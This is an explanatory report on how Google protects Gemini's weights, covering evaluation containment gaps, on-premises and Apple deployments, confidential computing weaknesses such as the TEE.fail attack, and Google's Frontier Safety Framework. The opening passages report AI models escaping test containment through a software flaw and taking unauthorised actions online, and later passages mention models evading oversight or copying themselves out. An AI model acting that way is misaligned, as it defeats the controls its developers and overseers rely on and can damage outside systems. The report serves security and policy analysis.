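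Blocking the internet may not be enough for the most capable models. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's July incident from the mistakes at Irregular. OpenAI had given its models no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and used it to get out. In Irregular's test, the internet connection was already open. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards would have prevented most incidents like its own, but warns that this may not hold as models improve.

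Developers also disagree about whether these tests should have internet access. OpenAI says that Irregular's exercises were supposed to be isolated. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it could underestimate a model. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, which is safer but makes the tests less realistic.

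Giving a model internet access deliberately also carries risks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which one of Anthropic's models was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

Google also tests its models' hacking skills itself, and a model that escaped containment during a test could reach Google's own systems. The simple methods that worked in May would probably achieve little there. BeyondCorp also checks the device, so guessing an employee's password would not be enough, and Irregular says that the real website its models attacked lacked several common protections. But a model searching for forgotten credentials inside Google might find more useful ones than those in a public repository. Google doesn't explain in its infrastructure papers whether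 DeepMind runs hacking tests in sandboxes or on separate machines, or which internal systems a model can contact during a test.

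## Gemini models that run outside Google's own data centres

Irregular, the contractor that ran the May test, probably never held a copy of Gemini's weights. Some of Google's customers do hold a copy on machines in their own buildings, because the law or their own rules keep their data off the public cloud. Google also puts small models on phones, lets Apple build on Gemini, and offers its TPUs to other companies' data centres. BeyondCorp and the guards at Google's data centres don't protect machines elsewhere.

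| Arrangement | Who holds the machine | Who controls access to the weights | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud | The customer or a hosting company | Presumably Google, through encryption | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro in 2025; Gemini 3.5 Flash by October 2026 |
| Google Cloud Dedicated (planned for Gemini) | Mostly local partners | Not announced | Not announced |
| Apple's largest model | Google | Apple controls the software | An Apple model close to Gemini's best in quality |
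| Apple's other models | Apple or the device's owner | Apple on its servers | Smaller models refined with Gemini's help |
| Gemini Nano | The device's owner | In practice, the device's owner | Google's smallest Gemini models |
| TPUs in other companies' data centres | The other company | The customer, for its own models | Usually not Gemini |

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google Distributed Cloud is a package of servers and software that works like Google's public cloud but is installed wherever the customer needs it. Google Cloud sells it in sizes from one server to hundreds of racks. In the connected version, Google manages the machines remotely. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes dedicated hardware that serves Gemini over the customer's local network. The air-gapped version has no connection to the internet or to Google. Google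 Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* recommends it for national security work and for data that must stay under one country's control.

Gemini became available on the platform in August 2025. SC Media lists three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. Customers don't need their own data centre, because hosting companies such as Cirrascale also offer Gemini on this platform, with or without a connection. When a hosting company runs the platform, its technicians work near the machines that hold the weights.

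An air gap, one of RAND's measures for SL5, protects the weights well against hackers who work over the internet. But it prevents Google's security staff from watching for intrusions, installing urgent fixes or shutting down a machine that someone has tampered with. They also can't see what people ask the model to do. In this respect, an air-gapped copy of Gemini resembles a stolen one, although the customer has signed a contract and received the model with its safeguards in place.

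Google also gives up the advantage of designing its own chips, because the air-gapped platform uses NVIDIA GPUs instead of TPUs. The latest are HGX B300 systems, which *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October.

A second product will spread copies of Gemini further. At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, Google announced plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of its cloud that mostly local partners operate, for companies and public bodies in Europe and elsewhere. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, by the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), reports that the partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months without contact with Google's servers, and in extreme cases can block Google's updates. European customers want that independence in case a foreign government tries to interfere, but a partner could also use it to refuse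 a security fix that Google considers essential.

Customers or partners on this platform can keep the master encryption keys for their data outside Google's infrastructure. These keys protect the customer's files from Google, not Google's model weights from the customer or partner. Google has not given a launch date for Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, and 葉 reports that some places with strict rules, such as France, will require separate approval.

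### How a customer can run a model without reading it

Confidential computing usually protects a tenant from a landlord, such as a bank that rents a server from Google. On a customer's premises the roles are reversed, because the customer controls the building and Google has a secret inside the machine. The same technology can work in this direction if it is combined with remote attestation, in which a machine proves to a distant computer which software it is running. The usual procedure for protecting a model has five steps:

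1. The model's owner encrypts the weights before they leave its data centre and withholds the key.
2. The customer's server opens a protected area, and the processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads there.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU makes a similar signed statement about itself.
4. A key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
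5. If everything matches, the service releases the key in a form that only the protected area can open.

An administrator who copies the disk gets only encrypted files. If the administrator changes the software to write the weights somewhere else, the fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google Distributed Cloud supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA says this protects prompts and fine-tuning data and doesn't mention model weights, but Google evidently intends it to protect weights too, since Google Cloud's documentation links to a tutorial called "Protect model weights and prompt data".

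The procedure is harder to run behind an air gap. A key service in Google's data centre can't reach a disconnected machine, so either the service or the key has to be inside the customer's perimeter. Google can approve the software before delivery, but if it later becomes suspicious, it can't withhold the key.

Attestation can also be trusted only if the secret in the processor stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered secrets that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation by observing the traffic between a processor and its memory. They could then make an unprotected machine look protected, including one that used NVIDIA's confidential computing. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these features to withstand physical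 attacks of this kind.

That reply is less worrying for a server in one of Google's data centres, where an attacker would first have to get past the guards and then open a machine unnoticed, whereas a customer's technician may have a key to the room. TEE.fail shows that confidential computing alone is weak protection for weights if the attacker has the machine. It doesn't show that anyone has extracted Gemini this way, and Google may have added protections against such an attack, such as tamper-resistant cases.

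Most customers have little reason to steal the model. A government agency, for example, can already use it. If the agency broke open its server, it would risk its contract and could face legal action. A hostile state that infiltrated a customer or bribed one of its technicians would be a more plausible thief. Each new site gives such a state another target, and it can choose the one with the weakest security.

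Software inside the protected area can have flaws as well. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running its AI models on servers while keeping users' requests private. This type of flaw can let someone reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The finder received $150,000. Attestation would not have caught the flaw, because it only confirms that a machine is running the approved program, even if that program has flaws.

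### Apple's Gemini-based models

In January 2026, Google and Apple announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). They did not disclose the price. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg figure of about $1 billion a year and a Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud contract, not a licence.

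Two months later, The Information reported that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". A person with direct knowledge of the arrangement said Apple could distil Gemini into smaller models for particular tasks. Apple may therefore have a contractual right to distil Gemini, which Google tries to stop Chinese developers from doing without permission. Gruber (2026), a writer who follows Apple closely, took the report to mean that Apple could also run the resulting models in its own data centres.

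In June, Apple presented the results, a family of five models that it calls "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (weights). Another two, one of them for images, run on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026) quotes an Apple vice president who called that model's quality "similar" to that of Google's frontier models.

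AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the Apple model closest in capability to the best Gemini models, runs in Google's cloud, and the Apple models that run elsewhere are less capable. Google holds the machines, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved.

Apple takes stricter precautions against its host than confidential computing alone provides. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak users' data, attestation relies on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who extracted the secret from one company's chip would still have to defeat the other. Apple also publishes the programs for outsiders to inspect. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the two companies built an open-source version of the software that runs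 underneath them. Apple designed these precautions to protect its users' requests, but a second root of trust would be just as useful to Google for protecting Gemini on a customer's premises.

It is harder to establish whether Apple holds any of Gemini's own weights. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." That rules out the new Siri being an ordinary Gemini model under another name. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple trained the four smaller models on proprietary data and refined them using Gemini's frontier models. Apple writes that all five models began from a common foundation, which it trained on cloud TPUs, but doesn't identify that foundation.

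These statements fit two arrangements. If Apple trained its models only on Gemini's answers, they could usefully reproduce some of Gemini's abilities without Apple ever having had Gemini's weights. If the common foundation was itself a Gemini model, Apple's models would contain altered versions of those weights. Federighi's statement also leaves open the possibility that Apple has a copy of a large Gemini model and uses it only as a teacher. "Complete access" could mean such a copy or unlimited use of Gemini on machines that Google controls, though the reference to Apple's own facilities makes a copy more likely. The report relies on one unnamed source, and neither company has publicly said who holds which weights.

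If Apple has a full copy, that copy is probably the most important exception to Google's control over its weights. Apple is a better custodian than most customers would be because it has its own security chips and a large security staff. But its employees would also be potential insider threats, and a thief could target whichever company was easier to break into.

### Gemini Nano on phones and in Chrome

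Google's smallest Gemini models have much less protection. Gemini Nano runs on phones and in Chrome on computers, where it can summarise a recording or help write a message without sending the text to a server. This requires the device to store the model's weights. A determined owner can copy them, and hobbyists posted a copy of the Chrome version online in 2024.

The first versions were tiny compared with the models in Google's data centres. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini lists them as having 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, each stored in four bits. The larger one takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, less than a thousandth the size of the 2 TB model in the earlier example. Limits on outgoing data would not protect these files, because Google itself sends them to millions of people.

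Google could encrypt the Nano file and have devices decrypt it only in protected hardware, but many computers that run Chrome lack suitable hardware, and the extra work would protect little of value. Nano can't do the difficult research or hacking that makes a frontier model worth stealing. A copy could still reveal something about how Google builds efficient models, but Google publishes much of that itself. In 2025, for example, it released the weights of Gemma 3n and said that the model shared its architecture with the next generation of Gemini Nano.

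### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google traditionally kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them. In 2025, however, the press reported that Google had agreed to place TPUs in a New York data centre for the cloud company Fluidstack, and that Meta was discussing using them in its own data centres from 2027.

TPUs supplied to another company do not come with Gemini on them. A customer such as Meta would want the chips for its own models, so the arrangement mainly exposes Google's hardware. The customer's staff can examine the machines, measure their performance and read the manuals needed to operate them. This information overlaps with what Ding stole, but a working chip reveals far less than its design files, and Google can decide which documents to hand over.

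The placement would matter more for model weights if Google also used the same sites to run Gemini. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described Google's first confidential TPU product, which could make this safer. But a site outside Google would still need the same physical protection as Google's own data centres.

### Why Google accepts the exposure

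Google's commercial reason for offering Gemini outside its own data centres is that some customers will not or cannot use it any other way. In the 2025 announcement that CIO Dive quotes, Google said these organisations had had to choose between adopting modern AI and protecting their data. If Google refused to deliver the model, a defence ministry could buy from a competitor or run an open model. Google says it is among the first large cloud providers to offer a frontier model behind an air gap, which gives it an advantage in a market where customers rarely change suppliers.

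Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year, roughly five times what RAND's source estimated it cost to train Gemini Ultra. Google benefits less directly from Nano. It doesn't pay for a data centre to answer questions that a phone can handle, and the feature works without a connection.

The loss from a theft also shrinks as a model ages. Once Google has released a better model, a rival with the old weights no longer matches Google's best, and attackers may be able to get similar abilities from open models. Google Distributed Cloud offers Gemma and Mistral models whose weights anyone can download. A thief who spent heavily to extract an older Gemini model might gain only a modest improvement over a free one.

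This argument is weaker for any unpublished methods that the weights reveal, because Google may still use an old model's methods in its newest one. The argument also depends on Google keeping its best models only in its own data centres, which it has not always done. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the first models on Google Distributed Cloud, was Google's leading general-purpose model when the platform began offering Gemini in August 2025.

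The gap had widened by late October 2026, when Lagonsin reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash, part of Google's line of faster, cheaper models, had become generally available on air-gapped systems. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier. There has been no public announcement of Argon or any other Gemini 4 model running on a customer's premises. The two open questions are what Apple's "complete access" covers and which model Google will put on Google Cloud Dedicated.

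## The security levels Google has promised for its models

Google also has a general policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, for protecting a model's weights wherever the model runs, based on what the model can do. Google tests its most capable models for a few dangerous abilities and recommends a particular level of security for any model that passes a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The framework is the closest Google has come to a public promise about Gemini's weights, but much of it consists of recommendations and examples, and Google can still decide that weaker protection is enough.

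### The first version and an early critic

Google published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework set thresholds for four kinds of ability: acting autonomously, helping with biological attacks, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It also described five levels of protection for model weights and compared the top four with an interim version of RAND's scale.

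| Google's level in 2024 | What Google would do | Rough RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Use two-factor sign-in, basic access controls and red-team tests | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Lock down the storage of models and checkpoints, and keep development models apart from production models | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Stop staff outside the core research team from reaching raw weights alone, unless the business needs it | 3 to 4 |
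| 3: High-trust developer environments | Make people who can reach weights alone use hardened workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Keep weights away from nearly all staff, even in pairs, and use TPUs with confidential computing | 5 |

These measures are much more specific to weights than anything Google told the British government or the OECD, but Google said only that it might apply them. It left the choice of security level for each threshold to later plans. Its firmest commitment was that if a model came close to a threshold before suitable protection was ready, Google would pause the model's development or release, or take other steps to keep it from crossing the threshold unprotected.

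In an online exchange that year, a critic argued that DeepMind shouldn't get much credit for a plan without commitments. The critic was also disappointed that some staff could access the model weights alone at every security level except the highest. Anthropic had said almost a year earlier that it was introducing two-party control, which the critic understood to mean that nobody at Anthropic could access the weights alone.

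Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher who helped develop the framework, replied that it left out many of RAND's measures because Google already had them in place. He gave two examples from RAND's level 3, an insider-threat programme and advanced red-teaming, though he said he didn't personally know the details. He doubted that Anthropic had meant its promise so strictly, because a company that rents computers from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider not to look at the weights. He said that DeepMind preferred to try the framework out before making commitments, and that its leaders took promises seriously and so thought carefully about which ones to make.

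Shah's informal reply is useful evidence that Google's protection went beyond RAND's SL2 in some respects by 2024, though he was not speaking as a security officer. It doesn't show that Google had reached SL3, because an organisation can have a good red team and an insider-threat programme and still let a single researcher copy a model.

### From SL2 to Level 2+

Google DeepMind lists three later versions: 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026.

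As Google revised the framework, it replaced its own security scale with RAND's and recommended a level for each threshold. It also changed the list of dangers. By the time Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covered harmful manipulation, and the biological category had grown to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN).

Before version 3.1, Google recommended plain SL2 for models that crossed a threshold for misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, counts the move to Level 2+ as one of the two main changes. The reviewer notes that Google issued no press release for this version. Instead, it added a note to its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025).

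The other main change was to add Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN threats, and the other covers a model that can get around basic oversight and might undermine human control. Google does not recommend a numbered security level for either and only has to judge that the existing protection is adequate.

### The five thresholds and Google's reasons

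The table summarises the thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the security level for each, and Google's main reason for choosing that level. "Uplift" means help beyond what people could get without generative AI.

| Threshold | What the model does | Recommended security | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm | Level 2+ | Defences are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging; but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be as capable as OC3 thieves |
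| Cyber uplift | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm | Level 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe results | Level 2+ | The harm builds up more slowly, and society can defend itself |
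| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, but the speed-up comes from a whole system, not from the weights alone |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful AI, perhaps with no effective defence against it |

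In its reasoning on CBRN threats, Google seems to assume that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. An amateur who wants help with a biological weapon probably can't break into Google, but could use the weights if someone more capable stole them and posted them online. Google itself mentions leaks in its reasoning. Admittedly, a state or a professional criminal would have little to gain from publishing such a model, and might fear the consequences. But weights can also spread by accident or through a thief's carelessness, so the relevant attacker is anyone who might let them out.

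On cyber attacks, Google acknowledges that states might want the model but recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them. Its case depends on defenders adapting quickly enough after a theft. CodeMender and the daily checks of Chrome are evidence that defence can be automated, but Chrome has a large team and updates itself. Many organisations run old software that nobody is fixing, and a thief could start using the stolen model against them on the day of the theft.

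For every threshold except CBRN uplift, Google also weighs how much security would harm innovation. Stricter controls slow research, since a researcher who waits an hour for permission to load a model will run fewer experiments. Google gives no figures for this harm, so it's hard to judge whether it justifies the lower levels.

The acceleration threshold has become less useful as a warning. In 2024, it applied to a model that could significantly accelerate research if a leading laboratory used it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 3.1, it applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. A model could therefore be capable of speeding up research for months before anyone measures the effect, and SL3 would be recommended only after that. Google does set "alert thresholds" a little below each CCL, which should give it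 some notice.

By contrast, a model could now reach the automation threshold sooner. The 2024 version required a model that could automate the entire research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Now the model only has to match the cost of a team at Google.

### How Level 2+ differs from SL3

Google defines Level 2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Those are almost exactly the attackers in RAND's OC3, the class that SL3 should probably stop. Google gives six examples of the extra measures:

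- dedicated teams that deal with insider risk
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted material
- red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Google had already described at least four of these, in whole or in part, in its 2023 reply to the British government and its public security documentation. Level 2+ may therefore describe what Google was already doing, so its introduction doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini's weights became harder to steal in April 2026. The new level is still useful, because a company will find a practice more awkward to drop once it has written it into its safety policy.

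According to Google's footnote on SL3, that level may include everything at Level 2+ plus measures to stop anyone acting alone from reaching the weights, harden the infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. The measures most likely to stop an authorised employee from copying a model therefore first appear in the examples for SL3, although Level 2+ is supposed to deal with insiders.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 people can each copy a model alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal it in any given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18%. If every copy required two people, the chance that at least two were willing would be less than 2%, and they would still have to find each other. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because colleagues can be careless or easy to deceive. Even so, background checks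 and an insider-risk team would have to be extremely good to achieve the same reduction on their own.

Level 2+ mainly relies on choosing trustworthy people and noticing when one of them misbehaves. Detecting misbehavior can be slow, as it was in Linwei Ding's case.

Google may well already restrict unilateral access to Gemini's weights. It says its security may "commonly exceed" the recommended levels, and many of its other services now require a colleague's approval for risky commands. If Google does restrict this access, it could describe Gemini's protection as SL3, or at least list this control under Level 2+, without telling an attacker much.

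### What the wording allows

Google writes in version 3.1 that its security levels follow RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures in RAND's report, which makes version 3.1 hard to use as a checklist. This is reasonable because RAND itself warned against treating its lists as a standard, and the right measures will change as attackers do. But a goal such as stopping a crime syndicate is much harder for an outsider to check than a measure such as keeping weights off laptops. Google could omit any given SL3 measure and still say that it meets SL3, as long as it believed its other controls had the same effect.

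Google also says it protects models using the Secure AI Framework and its "common security infrastructure", the chips, job controls and encryption that all its services share. That infrastructure is strong, but Google hasn't published which of the stricter controls apply to DeepMind's research jobs. The framework mentions one control aimed at weights, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which means limiting what people can do through the tools that access the weights, but it doesn't describe those tools.

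A clause on acceptable risk gives Google still more discretion. Google may further develop or release a model that has crossed a threshold if the model's weights have the recommended level of security. It may also do so if it judges the existing security adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding the security of other models with similar capabilities, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

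Suppose Google and two rivals each had a model past the acceleration threshold, and all three protected their weights at SL2. Each company could call its own security adequate because the other two did no more. All three might be following policies like Google's even though none of the models had SL3 protection.

Google's reasoning makes some sense for a single company. If a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from a competitor with weaker security, stronger security at Google prevents little harm to the public, though it still protects Google's business. The framework calls AI safety and security a global public good and says its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them, but Google doesn't promise to adopt them before others do.

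The same issue is most serious for SL4. Google recommends that level for models that can automate AI research, but emphasises that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This could be a call for an industry agreement or a condition on Google's own conduct. If it is a condition, Google would not have to provide SL4 while a competitor refused to. Its promise would then be least dependable for the threshold it describes as potentially catastrophic.

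Another weakness is that Google promises a full assessment of a new frontier model only before releasing it outside the company. That is early enough to decide whether customers should have the model, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. In 2024, Google also aimed to test models during development, at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power, data and better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 mentions checks on "various checkpoints" but gives no schedule. However, Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it applies security measures before models reach the thresholds, as part of ordinary development.

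Google also writes that it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. Waiting is reasonable for a new filter, which engineers can add in days, but risky for SL4. Isolating weights and strengthening data centres could take years, and Google sets its alert thresholds only "marginally" below the CCLs.

Under version 3.1, Google has to write a safety case when a model crosses a CCL. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body has to approve it before Google releases the model. Google bases the safety case on its deployment mitigations, such as filters, monitoring and training the model to refuse. For weight security, Google says only that it tests its infrastructure for weaknesses and keeps improving it, and no one has to write a separate argument that a thief couldn't steal the model.

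### What happened with Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, but not the CCL itself. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' policies, quotes Google's description of Gemini 3.1 Pro as better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached the thresholds for biological and cyber uplift.

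That wording leaves open whether Argon had crossed them. Tests can show that a model answers difficult questions about biology, but not how much it would help a group of amateurs build a weapon. Version 3.1 has rules for models that have reached a threshold and for models that haven't, but no explicit rule for when Google can't tell. The cautious course is to treat the threshold as crossed. Google would then either recommend Level 2+ for Argon's weights or have to judge that its existing security was adequate for another reason.

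Argon did not trigger the recommendation of SL3. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. This partial automation is a reason to prepare for SL3 now, because the threshold is met only after the acceleration has happened.

The Argon report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has five sections: training the model, safeguards while it runs, monitoring and closing accounts after launch, AI control (generally, limiting the harm that an uncooperative model could do), and trusted access. None of the five headings is about preventing the theft of weights. The chapters on misuse also include tests of whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, can get around Argon's safeguards.

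Headings are weak evidence, because a report can cover a subject in passing, and the section on AI control would naturally cover a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. But the headings fit the framework, which requires a detailed case from Google about safeguards but not about theft.

Most of these safeguards would be useless if someone stole the weights. If Google can't rule out that Argon would help someone make a biological weapon, securing them matters as much as all the protections that customers encounter.

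Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first withheld Argon from the public. This gave fewer people a chance to misuse or distil the model, but it didn't protect the weights from an employee or intruder who could already reach where Google stores them.

Argon is also no longer Google's newest model. On 10 November, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). DeepMind had used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. This use is defensive, but a model that can reason so well about secure software is a natural candidate for the cyber threshold. Under version 3.1, Google treats two versions as the same model if their abilities come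 mainly from the same original training run. If Carbon came from a different run than Argon, it needed its own assessment.

### How outsiders rate Google's security

Few outsiders can measure how well a developer guards its weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker pointed out that companies do not publicly state their actual security levels. The speaker added that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they were likely to move them into data centres. A developer that stored weights on researchers' machines would fall short even of SL2. The speaker was describing the industry, and there is no public evidence that DeepMind stores Gemini's weights this way.

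The more optimistic estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from June 2026, puts leading developers broadly at SL3. If that is true of Google, its weights already have more protection than the Level 2+ it recommends for a model that could help with biological weapons. The clause about matching other models would also do less harm, because the others would be at SL3 too. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with weights being on laptops.

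The essay's author also thinks a sudden jump in models' biological abilities is plausible within six to twelve months. New defences against a disease take much longer than that to develop and distribute. Google gives the same reason for protecting CBRN-capable models, but the author wants more protection than Google recommends because of it.

GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, covers the policy but not the controls behind it. It is positive overall and welcomes Level 2+ at a time when insiders are increasingly recognised as a serious risk. Its main criticism is about accountability. Google says responsibilities are clearly allocated, but does not say who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google also says it may involve outside experts "as needed", without explaining when or what they would see. Anthropic, by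 comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

These gaps matter for security because so much of version 3.1 depends on judgement. Google might decide, for example, that SL2 is adequate for a model because a rival's protection is no better. Outsiders don't know whether that decision would be made by Flynn, who runs DeepMind's security, or by an executive who also wants the model released on time.

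The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, two nonprofits that grade AI developers on safety, are similarly limited because they rely largely on what companies publish or choose to tell them. Their grades are therefore better evidence about Google's policies than about its security controls. A company could raise its grade by describing its security more fully without changing it, or score badly despite excellent security because it discloses little.

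### What the law requires Google to show

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. Developers may leave out details that would endanger their security or reveal trade secrets. The law does not set a minimum level of security, but developers must follow the framework they publish and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

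This gives companies a legal reason to word their commitments carefully. If Google promised that no employee could copy a model alone, a single exception might put it in breach. Saying that Level 2+ "may include" certain measures commits it to much less. Google's lawyers may have had other reasons for the phrase, such as the need to change security measures over time. Still, the law gives companies an incentive both to follow what they publish and to publish fewer specifics.

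The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. In 2025, Google signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend their security to stop, and these must include insiders as well as outside attackers who don't work for a government.

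Level 2+ names the same two groups. Google probably added the level at least partly to satisfy the code, although the change log in version 3.1 does not give that reason. The GovAI reviewer observes that Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with the Californian and European rules, while Google apparently hasn't, so Google's framework has to serve as both a safety policy and evidence of compliance.

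Neither law gives outsiders the initial decision about a particular model. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for developers. In it, a developer goes ahead only when it considers the risk acceptable, and independent assessment "may inform decisions". Google works in much the same way. It has promised only that it aims to inform governments if a model that has reached a CCL poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't mitigated. This promise would not cover a theft risk that Google considered acceptable.

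Companies that follow the code have to send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, including its security measures, but the public may see only a summary. European officials may therefore know more about how Google protects Argon's weights than Google has told anyone else.
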